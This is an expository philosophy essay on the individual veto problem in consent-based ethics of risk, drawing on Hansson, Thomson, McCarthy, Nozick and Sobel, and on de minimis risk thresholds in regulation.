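# The individual veto problem in consent-based ethics of risk

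## What is consent to a risk, and why might it be required?

The ethics of risk is the study of when people may morally expose one another to danger. Everyday activities often do this. A driver might hit a pedestrian, or a factory's fumes might make a neighbour ill, though on most days neither happens. One view, which philosophers and engineers borrowed largely from medicine, is that putting someone else at risk is permissible only if they agree. The individual veto problem is a difficulty for this view, and understanding it requires knowing what sort of agreement the view's defenders have in mind and why they insist on it.

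### Taking a risk and imposing one

A risk imposition is an act that exposes another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, illustrates this with a stock example. A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeping B's head, and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. B never finds out, and so suffers neither injury nor fright. Yet A plainly wronged B. A bystander could have used force to stop A, the state could justly punish A afterwards, and no amount of fun for A would excuse the act. Smith treats these as signs that A acted against one of B's rights. Since B was not injured, the obvious candidate is a right against the risk itself, though some philosophers prefer to say that bearing a risk is already a kind of harm.

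Professional risk analysts usually define risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity, a number that is the same whoever chose the danger. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that risks do not simply exist, because people take, run or impose them. He argues that it matters morally whether someone trying to make a fortune risks their own life or another person's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a reasonably complete account has to distinguish between taking a risk voluntarily, accepting a risk that someone else imposes, and having a risk imposed without accepting it. A climber on a loose cliff is in the first situation, a friend who knowingly ties on to the same rope is in the second, and a walker on the path below, under the falling stones, is in the third.

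In real cases, how freely people choose a risk is a matter of degree. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from a liquefied natural gas facility, which tends to fall on people without their choosing it, with the danger from eating saturated fat, which people choose more freely. But someone who lives beside the gas facility could perhaps move, at some expense.

### What consent does

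Actual consent is permission that a person really gives for someone else to do a particular thing to them, under a particular description. Valid consent changes the moral character of the act, an effect some philosophers call consent's moral "magic". It makes a surgeon's cut into a patient's abdomen an operation rather than an assault. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, gives the traditional reason, which is that people who consent to a treatment authorise it, so it does not injure them in the relevant sense.

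Someone who consents to a risk agrees to be exposed to a possible harm, not to the harm itself. For example, a patient may agree to an operation that carries a small chance of death from the anaesthetic. If the patient dies despite careful work, the surgeon has not wronged them.

Consent extends only as far as the description under which it was given. In O'Neill's example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. Similarly, a resident who agrees to live beside "a warehouse" has not consented to the tank of chlorine inside it if nobody mentioned the tank.

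The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three conditions for valid consent in medicine. The patient must have the capacity to decide. The patient must also have adequate information, which lawyers have defined in three ways: what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know given their own values. Finally, the choice must be voluntary, which rules out coercion. Coercion is roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or should be, unless they agree.

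Voluntary consent requires the freedom to refuse, but it is not obvious how good the alternative to agreeing must be. Suppose a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some ethicists hold that his consent is involuntary because he has no decent option. But a rich patient whose only alternative to a very unpleasant drug is death has no decent option either, and it would be absurd to say that doctors may not treat her. One reply is that an offer makes consent involuntary when it takes options away, as a robber's does, whereas the trial gives the poor man another option. This seems right about the robber, but it may be too lenient toward anyone who profits from another person's desperation. The same worry applies when a poor town accepts a hazardous plant for the jobs.

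Consent must meet certain conditions to be valid, such as being informed, but a refusal usually stands without meeting them. A competent adult might refuse a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding of the medical facts, when there is no time to correct it. Consent this uninformed would be invalid, yet medical practice still forbids the staff to restrain the patient and operate.

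### Why a patient may refuse

Requiring consent lets a single patient with no medical expertise block a treatment that several physicians recommend. The usual example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds and may die as a result. The Stanford entry rightly calls this "veto power".

Doctors and the law can allow such a veto because the treatment concerns one body. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, says that the patient makes the final decision about whether a given treatment is acceptable for herself. If the refusal is foolish, the person who refused suffers most of the harm, and other patients can still have the same treatment. Refusals sometimes harm other people too. A family may lose a parent, and future patients may go without a drug if nobody volunteers for a risky trial. But these harms are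 mostly indirect, and consent is no longer required where a refusal would put third parties in severe danger. During a public health emergency, for example, the authorities may isolate people by force.

### Real permission and imagined permission

Hypothetical consent is the permission a person would give under imagined conditions. For example, doctors who perform emergency surgery on an unconscious woman do not have her permission, but they can say she would have given it had she been awake and able to decide. Some philosophers extend this idea from emergencies to whole systems of rules that people would accept under suitable imagined conditions.

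Tacit consent is actual consent given without words, as when a patient sees the needle and silently holds out an arm. O'Neill warns against applying this idea too broadly, since people may be silent because they haven't noticed, are idle or fear the consequences of dissent. Residents' silence therefore doesn't show that they have all accepted the fumes from the factory at the end of their street.

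Actual and hypothetical consent differ in practice when somebody objects. A person can withhold actual consent by saying no. Hypothetical consent depends on what she would agree to if she were better informed or more reasonable, so others may conclude that she consents even while she refuses. Those who want consent to protect people from imposed risk therefore usually mean actual consent. From here on, "consent" means actual consent.

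### Rights that can give way

The demand for consent usually rests on a claim about rights. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) states that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. On this view, consent matters because the holder of a right can waive it. How strictly consent is required depends on how strong the right is.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch while you are out of town. Thomson thinks that others may break the box open and give the child the drug. They infringe your rights, meaning that they act against them, but they do not violate them, because to violate a right is to infringe it without sufficient justification. Thomson argues that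 you have a right even in this emergency, because the rescuers would afterwards owe you at least part of the cost of the box and the drug, and it is hard to see why they would owe you anything if you had no right.

A right of this kind is a prima facie right, which means it holds unless a strong enough reason overrides it, whereas an absolute right would hold whatever the reasons against it. Thomson thinks that property rights are clearly not absolute and that some rights are much more stringent than others. If saving the child required killing you, for example, the child's need would not override your right not to be killed.

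Thomson then supposes that the rescuers reach you by telephone and you say no. Breaking into the box now seems more suspect, since they would be acting against your wishes as well as without your permission. Even so, she does not treat your refusal as settling the matter. Much depends on what the thing is worth to its owner. Your refusal carries little weight if the rescuers need only snap a toothpick on your desk to save a life, but it carries more if they must destroy the last surviving photograph of your dead mother.

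McCarthy applies this structure to risk. Self-defence and similar cases aside, he gives two main ways in which imposing a risk can be permissible. The person at risk may consent, or the good the act does may sufficiently outweigh the burden on that person, probably by a wide margin. Exposing someone to radiation for an experiment fails the second test, so it needs consent. McCarthy adds that even when the good is large enough, whoever imposes the risk ought to ask first, unless asking would be too burdensome. This duty to ask does not require obtaining consent. The claim that imposing a risk requires consent therefore has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, consent is one of several ways a risk can be permissible, and people deserve to be asked when that is feasible. On the strong reading, imposing a risk without consent is always wrong, and only this reading gives everyone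 the power to refuse that a patient has.

### From the clinic to the factory

Asveld traces the proposal to use informed consent for technological risks back to work by Martin and Schinzinger in 1983. The case for it begins with a distinction between technical and moral questions. How likely a tank is to leak is largely a technical question, although even here the experts' estimates rest on assumptions that science cannot settle. Whether the risk is worth taking is a moral question, and engineers have no special authority over it. Asveld mentions opponents of a new generation of mobile phone masts who dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". They objected because they thought the product was not worth any risk, not because they were mistaken about radiation. This is a good argument for giving lay people a say, but it does not show that each of them should have the final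 say. Asveld herself concludes that the individual should have less decisive authority over technology than over medical treatment.

A deeper reason is dissatisfaction with the main alternative, which is to add up the expected harms and benefits and choose the option with the best total. Hansson describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic advantages to the whole population outweigh the health risks it creates, so it would pass a standard risk-benefit analysis. But the people next door carry the entire health risk and receive only a small share of the economic gain. Hansson objects that the analysis adds up advantages and disadvantages without regard to whose they are, so a large enough gain for one person can always outweigh the danger to another.

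Philosophers call the fact behind this complaint the separateness of persons. Someone who puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache also gets the benefit. With the Swedish factory, no single person both breathes the fumes and enjoys the national total. In a person-by-person justification, we try to respect this by asking whether the arrangement is defensible to each individual, given what that individual stands to gain and lose. Consent is an attractive test here, since a neighbour who freely accepts the arrangement has judged it from her own position.

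Hansson illustrates the conflict with a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. If the only competent repairman at hand goes in, he will fix the leak but face a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion. If the gas is instead let out into the surroundings, 10,000 people will each face a 0.001 probability of dying from it. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he does not, so minimising total expected harm requires the managers to send him. Yet his risk would be 900 times that of any neighbour, and Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker may refuse to send him, on the ground that it would be unfair to him and would infringe his rights.

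How convincing this is depends a good deal on the numbers. The Stanford entry on risk gives a milder version, in which 100 people each face a 0.01 probability of death. Expected deaths are then 0.9 if one person is sent in and 1 if the hundred are exposed. If the hundred risks are independent, the chance that anyone dies is about 63 percent, against 90 percent for sending one person in, so sparing that person looks reasonable. In the original version, sparing the repairman means around ten deaths on average, and one might reasonably hesitate.

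Smith, however, adapts an example of McCarthy's in which a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. Anyone who considered only the largest individual risk would choose the river, which seems wrong because somebody will probably be harmed there. A person-by-person view therefore needs some way to account for how many people are at risk, and McCarthy suggests that the rights of the many people downstream combine into a stronger constraint.

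The gas leak does not by itself show that consent is necessary, because a rule against very large individual risks could protect the repairman without anyone asking him. But suppose he volunteers, knowing the odds. Most people would think the moral situation had changed completely, even though the expected deaths are the same as if the managers had ordered him in, because he is now taking the risk rather than having it imposed on him. The neighbours, however, have not volunteered to be exposed to the gas. If each of them may refuse the risk as a patient may refuse treatment, then so may anyone who lives near a road or a coal fire, and a single refusal would be enough to stop everyone else from driving or burning coal.

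## How does requiring consent give every person a veto?

The veto objection applies to the strong reading of the consent requirement. It runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to expose a person to a risk unless that person consents.
2. Almost every activity exposes many people to some risk.
3. Where many people are at risk, at least one of them will almost certainly refuse.
4. So almost every activity is wrong.

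Hansson raises the objection against contract theories, which base morality on an agreement among all the people it binds. Such a theory would naturally deal with risk by requiring everyone involved to agree. But if this means actual consent, Hansson points out, you can forbid anyone to drive in your town, since every car slightly raises your chance of being hit. Your neighbour can forbid you to heat your house with coal, because the smoke adds a little to the dangers to her health. People could all block one another in this way, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* makes the same point about industry. Even a factory that society needs would be almost impossible to site if its emissions might disturb the people nearby and each of them had to agree.

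Requiring consent gives each person a veto only if an activity cannot avoid exposing those who refuse. A hospital can withhold a drug from one patient and still give it to others, but a power station cannot keep its smoke away from a single resident who objects. The only way to respect her refusal is to shut the station down, so her right to decide about her own exposure also gives her power over what everyone else may do.

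People can refuse some technological risks individually, as they can refuse a drug. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) discuss engineered nanomaterials, substances manipulated at a minute scale to give them new properties, such as higher reactivity. Toxicologists disagree about how hazardous these materials are, and Shrader-Frechette has argued that governments must help citizens secure their right to free informed consent to the risks. Spruit and colleagues accept that consent is unsuitable where a whole population shares the exposure, so they apply it to consumers and workers. A shopper who distrusts a shoe polish containing nanomaterials can choose not to buy it without stopping anyone else from doing so. A worker can in principle decline to handle nanomaterials, though Spruit and colleagues warn that dependence on an employer may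 make agreement less than voluntary. The veto problem therefore concerns shared exposure, such as that from roads, chimneys and power stations.

### The odds that everyone agrees

Premise 3 requires very little cynicism about human nature. Suppose each person agrees to a proposal with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* people agree is then 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 people this is about 0.37. For 10,000 people it is roughly one in 22,000, even though on average only ten of them would refuse. For an even chance of unanimous agreement among 10,000 people, each person's probability of refusing would have to be only about one in 14,000.

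A town also needs permission for more than one activity. If 1,000 residents all had to approve twenty activities, and each answer had an independent 99.9% chance of being yes, the chance that all twenty would pass would be about two in a billion.

In practice, people's answers are not independent, because neighbours talk to each other and trust the same local doctor, so unanimity is more likely than calculated. If everyone followed the doctor, the town would be unanimous whenever the doctor approved. But people also disagree about what is worth a risk, as the opponents of mobile phone masts did, and a single resident who disagrees with the doctor can block the proposal. A probability of 0.999 is also a high estimate for anything as unpopular as a chemical plant.

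Premise 1 can rule out an activity even if nobody refuses, because it requires each person's consent, and infants and people who have never heard of the factory upwind cannot give it. A defender could weaken the premise so that it forbids imposing a risk on people only if they object. This would solve the problem with infants, perhaps by letting their parents object for them, but every competent adult would still have a veto.

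### Other problems with asking everyone

Hansson later made the veto one of three objections to extending informed consent from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business. Another is that nobody can identify the affected group precisely enough to ask its members. A doctor knows who the patient is, but the operators of a coal plant would have to decide whether to ask the people within five kilometres or everyone the wind might reach, and whether to ask again when new families move in. If they chose a distance, they would be deciding, without asking the people beyond it, that the risk to those people was too small to matter.

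Hansson gives most weight to the objection that requiring consent reduces the public to accepting or rejecting ready-made proposals. Residents who must say yes or no to a chlorine warehouse have no part in deciding whether to put it elsewhere, or whether the town needs one. This is almost the reverse of the veto objection, which is that consent gives people too much power. Hansson's objection may be somewhat overstated, because a company that needs a resident's signature has a strong motive to ask what would change her mind. Still, she might have had a good idea about the site long before the company had a proposal for her to sign.

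The veto problem does not rule out consent between a company and an individual customer or employee, and Hansson allows that consent may apply there. In *Collective Informed Consent and Decision Power*, Varelius (2009) discusses the separate question of how much power each member of a group should have.

### Rights against very slight risks

Philosophers who start from rights instead of agreements run into the same difficulty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm would itself violate someone's rights, and he doubted that anyone could find a principled threshold. The question is especially awkward for theories in the tradition of John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that every man has a property in his own person. On such theories people own their bodies, so nobody may take your spare kidney without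 your permission, whether or not you would miss it and however much good it would do someone else.

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that Lockean theories may be both too strict and too lenient. People usually associate Lockean rights with a government that leaves business alone. But pollution drifts across property lines, so a theory that forbids every uninvited crossing would severely restrict the freedom that Lockeans have traditionally wanted to protect. The theory may also be too permissive about unwanted risks that happen to cause no damage. If A fires an empty chamber at B, who is asleep, no bullet crosses the boundary of B's body. A Lockean could treat the risk itself as a crossing, which would explain why A wronged B. But then every car would cross the boundaries of thousands of people, even if it never hit anyone.

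Sobel, in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, traces the problem to two ideas that libertarians tend to combine. The first is that no harm is too small to infringe a right, so even stealing a pin counts. The second is that every infringement takes the same amount of social good to justify, whether someone takes a pin or a kidney. Together they imply that flying a plane over someone's head infringes her rights even if the chance that it will crash into her is one in a trillion, and that this infringement is as hard to justify as a grave one. Lighting a fire would require the consent of everyone the smoke might affect. Even throwing a stick for a dog would be wrong, since it might hit somebody out of sight. Sobel calls this the conflation problem because the theory treats trivial and serious intrusions alike.

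Trivial harms that are certain to occur also create the problem. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant that comes from driving, flying, mowing the lawn and making toasters. Its only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. The itch is worse for people who have had more of the pollutant land on them, but it is never more than annoying. Since people own their skin, whoever releases the pollutant infringes their rights. If each infringement were as serious as taking a kidney, nothing could justify the total, and much of the world's economy would have to shut down.

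### Does a refusal have to be final?

Each version of the argument so far assumes that one person's refusal is enough to make an activity wrong. A defender of consent could replace premise 1 with a weaker claim, that exposing people to a risk without their consent infringes their rights. It would then follow that almost every activity infringes somebody's rights. This is surprising, but it does not make the activities wrong, because an infringement with sufficient justification is not a violation. Someone who refused would have a complaint, and perhaps a claim to compensation, but not a veto.

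Some theorists do hold the position Hansson attacks. In the kind of contract theory he considers, agreement makes an act permissible, so it is hard to see what could outweigh a refusal. Some rights theorists are nearly as strict. Sobel reports that the philosopher Peter Vallentyne considers it unjust to injure one person slightly against her will even to save millions, though Vallentyne describes himself as a reluctant absolutist. Nozick left open whether a right might give way to avert a "catastrophic moral horror", but an exception this narrow does not cover everyday risks such as driving to the shops.

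The weaker claim also faces an objection. Smith imagines A putting bread in a toaster, which creates perhaps one chance in billions that a fire will kill A's neighbour B. On McCarthy's view, A permissibly infringes B's right. Smith finds this jarring, since A's only reason is wanting some toast. If so slight a desire can justify infringing a right, the right does not seem to matter much. Philosophers call this problem the "cheapening of rights".

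One way to reduce the worry is to show that A has more at stake. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, holds that people have a right against others' exposing them to relevant risks without sufficient reason, but that everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He therefore distinguishes risks whose general prohibition would unduly restrict people's freedom from risks whose general permission would unduly damage their well-being. On this view, we should weigh B's safety against A's freedom to use an ordinary kitchen rather than against one slice of toast, since a rule against one-in-billions risks would forbid nearly everything A does there. This seems a better account of the stakes, though we still need some way to sort the two kinds of risk.

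Sobel recommends that self-ownership theories let rights differ in strength, as Thomson does, so that justifying a small infringement requires less good than justifying a large one. Sobel notes that such a theory would still differ from adding up harms and benefits, because it could forbid imposing a harm on one person to spare others five times as much. The neighbours of Hansson's polluting factory would therefore keep some protection even if the factory's total benefits to the country exceeded its total harms.

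But someone has to decide how strong each right is. If the strength depends on how much the owner minds, then a resident who is terrified of radiation has a strong claim against a phone mast, while her easygoing neighbour has hardly any. Sobel observes that people who mind little would lose much of the protection that libertarians promised everyone. The most anxious person in town would also probably regain something close to a veto. Using an objective measure of how serious the infringement is would instead deny her that veto, but Sobel thinks this abandons self-ownership because it disregards the owner's own assessment. It would also trouble anyone who wanted to require consent so that the neighbours, rather than experts, could judge whether a risk was worth bearing.

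### When every option is risky

Hansson adds that actual consent does not help much when every option carries some risk and everyone claims the right to avoid the risks that others want to impose. His examples of the car and the coal fire do not quite show this. If you veto my driving and I veto your coal, we can both stay home without heat. That outcome is bad but permissible, because neither of us has wronged the other.

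In other cases, even doing nothing imposes a risk that someone has refused. Suppose a water company can either keep an ageing reservoir full, which endangers the village below the dam, or drain it through a second valley, which endangers the farms there. If one villager refuses the first plan and one farmer refuses the second, the company acts wrongly whichever it chooses, and doing nothing leaves the reservoir full. The managers in Hansson's gas leak example may be in the same position if the repairman will not go in and one of the 10,000 neighbours will not accept the risk from the gas.

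A defender might reply that such cases are rare, and that people can usually avoid imposing risks by not acting. This reply relies on the common view that it is worse to harm someone than to let harm happen. It may be right about private individuals, but it leads toward a different problem, which arises even if nobody refuses consent. *The Paralysis Argument* starts from the fact that many everyday actions have major long-term consequences that nobody can foresee. The paper argues that this fact, combined with the usual constraints on doing harm, implies that we should try to do as little as possible, which it treats as absurd.

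The reply is weaker still for governments. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, cites political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom for the view that a government that does nothing is still choosing a policy. A town council that bans cars imposes the ban on people who need to drive, while one that allows cars imposes traffic on everyone else. If some residents object to each policy, the council cannot have everyone's consent. Rae concludes that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible in political decisions.

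Specifying what happens when people do not agree avoids the deadlock, but the outcome then depends largely on which default is chosen. Suppose that only changes require consent. An old coal plant may then keep running without anyone's consent, while a single resident can stop the town from replacing it with a cleaner one. If every activity instead requires consent to continue, the same resident can close the old plant, and the people who depend on its electricity cannot stop her. One person has a veto in both cases, but it protects different people, so requiring everyone to agree does not by itself settle whose refusal counts.

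### Absurd or merely demanding?

The argument assumes that a moral principle must be mistaken if it forbids almost every activity. Not everyone would agree. Sobel quotes the libertarian Murray Rothbard, who thought the remedy for air pollution was to forbid anyone from putting pollutants into the air. His refusal to compromise has some merit. Whole economies once depended on slavery, and the economic cost of abolishing it did not justify keeping it. Perhaps we should likewise have to give up driving if it really did wrong every pedestrian.

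This defence would be stronger if the burden fell mainly on those who impose the risks. An ordinary demanding duty requires one person to give something up so as not to wrong another. A universal veto would also take away the ambulances, heating and hot food of the people it was supposed to protect, and some of them would probably die sooner. Sobel finds a similar tension within libertarianism. Libertarians often define liberty as the freedom to do whatever violates nobody's rights, and on that definition a ban on rights-violating pollution doesn't take away any liberty. Yet Nozick protested that a society would "ill fit a picture of a free society" if it prohibited risky actions whenever the person acting lacked the means or the insurance to compensate possible victims. He evidently also thought of liberty as having a wide range of things one may do. If people want control over their bodies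 partly so that they can lead their own lives, a rule that forbids almost everything they might do defeats much of that purpose.

The charge of absurdity therefore seems to defeat the claim that every refusal must be final, but it leaves open whether some refusals should be. The most persuasive examples, such as the toaster and the plane, combine a minute risk with an activity that many people need or enjoy. The repairman facing a 0.9 probability of death is in a very different position, and one could hold that his refusal is final without giving anyone a veto over the use of toasters.

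### The exemption problem

Hansson responds by changing the question philosophers had usually asked, which was how to extend a moral theory from harms that are certain to harms that are only possible. If a theory forbids killing, for example, what does it imply about an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing? Hansson calls this the causal dilution problem. He thinks it wrongly assumes that we can judge a risky act from the probability and value of each outcome alone, when we also need to know who is exposing whom to the danger, with what intentions and with whose consent.

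He therefore proposes what he calls the exemption problem. He grants everyone a prima facie right not to be exposed, through other people's actions, to a risk of damage to such things as their health or property, and then asks what conditions override this right. Consent no longer has to justify every risk by itself, and a refusal does not automatically stop an activity. But the person who refuses still has the right without having to justify her refusal, and the driver or the factory owner has to show why an exemption applies.

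Hansson specifies that a good enough reason, such as a factory's usefulness, overrides the right without cancelling it. The overridden right keeps some force, so the factory's owner still owes the neighbours something. In Thomson's example, the rescuers who break open your box then owe you for the drug. The owner might similarly have to warn the neighbours, fit better filters when they become affordable, or pay for medical checks.

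Two simple answers to the exemption problem fail, one because it permits too much risk and the other because it permits too little. *Risk Ethics* describes a "collectivist" principle, which permits a risk whenever a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it, and an "individualist" principle, which permits it only when a greater benefit to the exposed person does. The collectivist principle would permit the Swedish factory to endanger its neighbours for the sake of the national economy. The individualist principle protects the neighbours, but it also lets minorities prevent social progress. A resident who gains nothing from strangers driving through her town could still have their cars stopped, even though this principle doesn't require consent. Hansson looks for an answer between the two, in a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits each person it exposes. A narrower exemption would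 cover only risks as small as the toaster's.

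## Are some risks too small to need consent?

Most of the absurd vetoes would disappear if nobody needed permission to impose a risk as small as the toaster's. A de minimis threshold sets a level of risk below which exposing someone needs neither consent nor justification. The name comes from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. If the risk from planes passing overhead falls below the threshold, a woman may still object to it, but her refusal doesn't make the flight wrong.

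People already tend to ignore small risks. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of a cook who is missing an ingredient and wonders whether to drive to the shops. The cook may think about how long it will take or whether the shops are open, but probably not about killing someone on the way. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may weigh a high risk of side effects against a medicine's likely benefits and accept it, whereas someone who treats a risk as de minimis leaves it out of the weighing.

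### Where to draw the line

The simplest proposal is to require consent only when the probability of harm is above a cutoff. Another is to set the cutoff on expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose that losing a finger is a hundredth as bad as dying. With a probability cutoff of one in a million, people could impose up to a one-in-a-million chance of either harm without consent. An expected-harm cutoff that allows the same chance of death would also allow a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a lost finger.

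Hansson found that the most commonly proposed limits for the risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that hardly anyone suggests a limit above 1 in 10,000. He adds that these figures describe which risks people accept and do not show which risks are acceptable.

American regulators have written such numbers into their procedures, and Adler (2007) lists several in *Why De Minimis?*. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to consider stricter emission standards if a pollutant added more than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person. The Food and Drug Administration used the same figure for certain food additives, but applied it to a consumer at the 90th percentile of exposure, so one consumer in ten could face more. The workplace regulator would not act on a carcinogen if the added risk over a working life was substantially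 below one in a thousand. The safety goal for people living near a nuclear reactor came to a one-in-two-million yearly risk of prompt death from an accident.

These limits differ more than they seem to. One in two million a year adds up to about 35 in a million over a seventy-year life, and the workplace figure is looser still. One could defend the looser limit by saying that workers choose their jobs, but it would then rest partly on their consent, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

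### Risks that nobody can detect

Some people have proposed that a risk is too small to need consent if science cannot detect the harm. Hansson tests this idea with three imaginary chemicals, each of which gives cancer to an extra five people in a thousand. Substance A causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. Substance B raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15. Researchers can detect the excess but cannot tell which patients the chemical made ill. (With only a thousand people, they might not detect even the excess, since chance alone would produce 15 or more cases about one time in twelve.) Substance C raises the number of lung cancers from 100 to 105, an increase hidden by ordinary variation. A detectability rule would therefore ignore substance C, although it harms as many people as substance A.

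The hidden effects can be large. Hansson gives the rule of thumb that studies of human populations reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10 percent or more. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as coronary disease or lung cancer is around 10 percent, so an exposure could raise a person's lifetime risk of death by about one percentage point without anyone being able to show it. In a city of 100,000 people, that would mean a thousand extra deaths, whereas a limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow one.

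Hansson uses the term "ethical gap" for the distance between the risks that science can detect and the risks that people regard as minor, and he estimates it at two to four orders of magnitude. One way to bridge it is a safety factor. If the smallest detectable risk is 1 in 100 and the acceptable one is 1 in 100,000, regulators would need a factor of 1,000. Adler reports that for food additives that do not cause cancer, regulators typically take the dose at which animals show no ill effect and divide it by 100. Toxicologists have traditionally assumed that a low enough dose of such a substance does no harm.

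Adler considers the objection that nobody could ever prove a violation if the harm is undetectable. He answers that proof after the event matters to courts, which have to trace a particular death to its cause, but matters less to regulators, who act beforehand. Such proof also matters less for consent, because people give it beforehand. A resident deciding whether to agree to a factory wants to know how likely it is to kill her, and would take little comfort in knowing that nobody could later show that it had.

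### Nozick's pin

Nozick also doubted that anyone could find a principled threshold for expected harm. He pointed out that in the natural-rights tradition, even "stealing a penny or a pin" violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum for harms that are certain, it is hard to see why there should be one for harms that are only possible.

Using a single cutoff for expected harm has awkward results. Adler values preventing one expected death at six million dollars. If a pin is worth one cent, stealing it does roughly as much expected harm as imposing a one in 600 million chance of death. A cutoff low enough to forbid stealing the pin would also forbid any greater chance of death, including the one in a million that regulators ignore. Raising the cutoff enough to allow that risk would also allow anyone to steal six dollars.

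Hansson concedes that a theory need not treat a slight chance of a large harm like a slight harm. He still thinks the objection succeeds, because these theories protect each person so uncompromisingly that any limit on either would have to come from outside the theory. This seems right about the tradition Nozick had in mind, but the objection has less force against someone who requires consent in order to protect people's lives and bodies and never held that taking a pin was a serious wrong.

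Sobel discusses the libertarians Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, who suggest that self-ownership might make exceptions for incursions that are very improbable or very slight. In their example, someone putting out a dangerous fire accidentally sends a chip of stone flying a hundred yards, where it flicks another person's hand. Sobel replies that a tiny increase in risk would then make an enormous moral difference if it crossed the threshold, while a much larger increase below the threshold would make none. The state could also hold a lottery in which each citizen had a minute chance of losing their organs to people who needed them, without infringing anyone's rights.

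McCarthy avoids the problem by drawing no line, since his right against risk covers even the smallest risks. The smaller the risk, the less good is needed to justify infringing the right, and he argues that it is then unclear what a line between high and low risks would add. He also thinks a line would give the wrong answer in cases that differ only in intention. Suppose he takes a Sunday drive for pleasure that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road. This seems permissible. Now suppose he gets the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chambered gun. Many people would call that wrong, but if a one-in-a-million risk is too small to count, Jones has no right against it.

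In Sobel's version of the sliding scale, an infringement is perhaps permissible only if it does at least twenty times as much good as harm. Adler's example of a polluting factory shows how such a multiplier would work. Compared with a cleaner process, the factory's process saves 70 million dollars a year but is expected to cause ten more deaths, which at six million dollars each is a cost of 60 million. It would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a multiplier of twenty, the savings would have to reach 1.2 billion, so the process would be wrong. If the risks were a hundredth as large, the required saving would be 12 million and the process would pass. But if the savings were also a hundredth as large, it would fail again, even though nobody would face a risk above one in a million and a threshold set at that level would therefore permit it.

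The Sunday drive is harder to justify on this view. A one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones has an expected cost of six dollars, so the drive would have to be worth 120 dollars to McCarthy. A real drive past one house is surely far safer than that, so it would need to be worth much less. Sobel also accepts that one multiplier may not suit every case and suggests a higher one for intended harms, which would distinguish the drive from the roulette.

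Graduated rights seem to me a better answer to the pin example than any threshold, because they explain why the pin matters a little and the kidney a lot. They are also a bigger concession, because a large enough benefit can outweigh almost any refusal, whereas a threshold leaves every refusal above it as final as before.

In *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie (1986) thought that Nozick's argument could be answered but that a different argument defeated rights theories. Such theories test an action against the claims of one individual at a time. If someone disposes of chemical waste in a way that spreads a small risk over many farms, each farmer's share may be too slight to infringe a right, but a single owner of all the farms would have a right against the same action. McKerlie found the action objectionable whoever owned the land.

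### Ten thousand small risks

Suppose that 10,000 independent sources each add one in a million to a person's yearly risk of death. Her chance of dying from one of them is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 percent a year. Over forty years it is about one in three. If risks of up to one in a million a year were exempted from consent, every source would fall within the limit and she could not veto any of them.

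McKerlie's notes distinguish two ways that small risks can add up to a large one. In a "conspiracy", different people each impose a small risk on the same victim. In "repeated non-offenses", which the philosopher David Lewis suggested, one person does so again and again. Both are possible because we usually judge actions one at a time, and a company could exploit this habit by dividing one dangerous plant into a hundred less dangerous ones.

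Even a single act can raise the problem. Smith imagines a householder drilling into a wall that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown. If the threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 15,000, he may ignore each possibility separately. But the chance of "asbestos" of either kind is 1 in 10,000, so he may not ignore the risk under that description, even though the wall is the same.

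The obvious solution is to apply the threshold to the total risk. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, found that such thresholds are usually helpful or harmless, but that the risk level a regulator announces can differ greatly from the level people end up facing. Mumpower therefore recommended judging the whole portfolio of risks. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a definition of de minimis risk should also account for multiple sources of risk.

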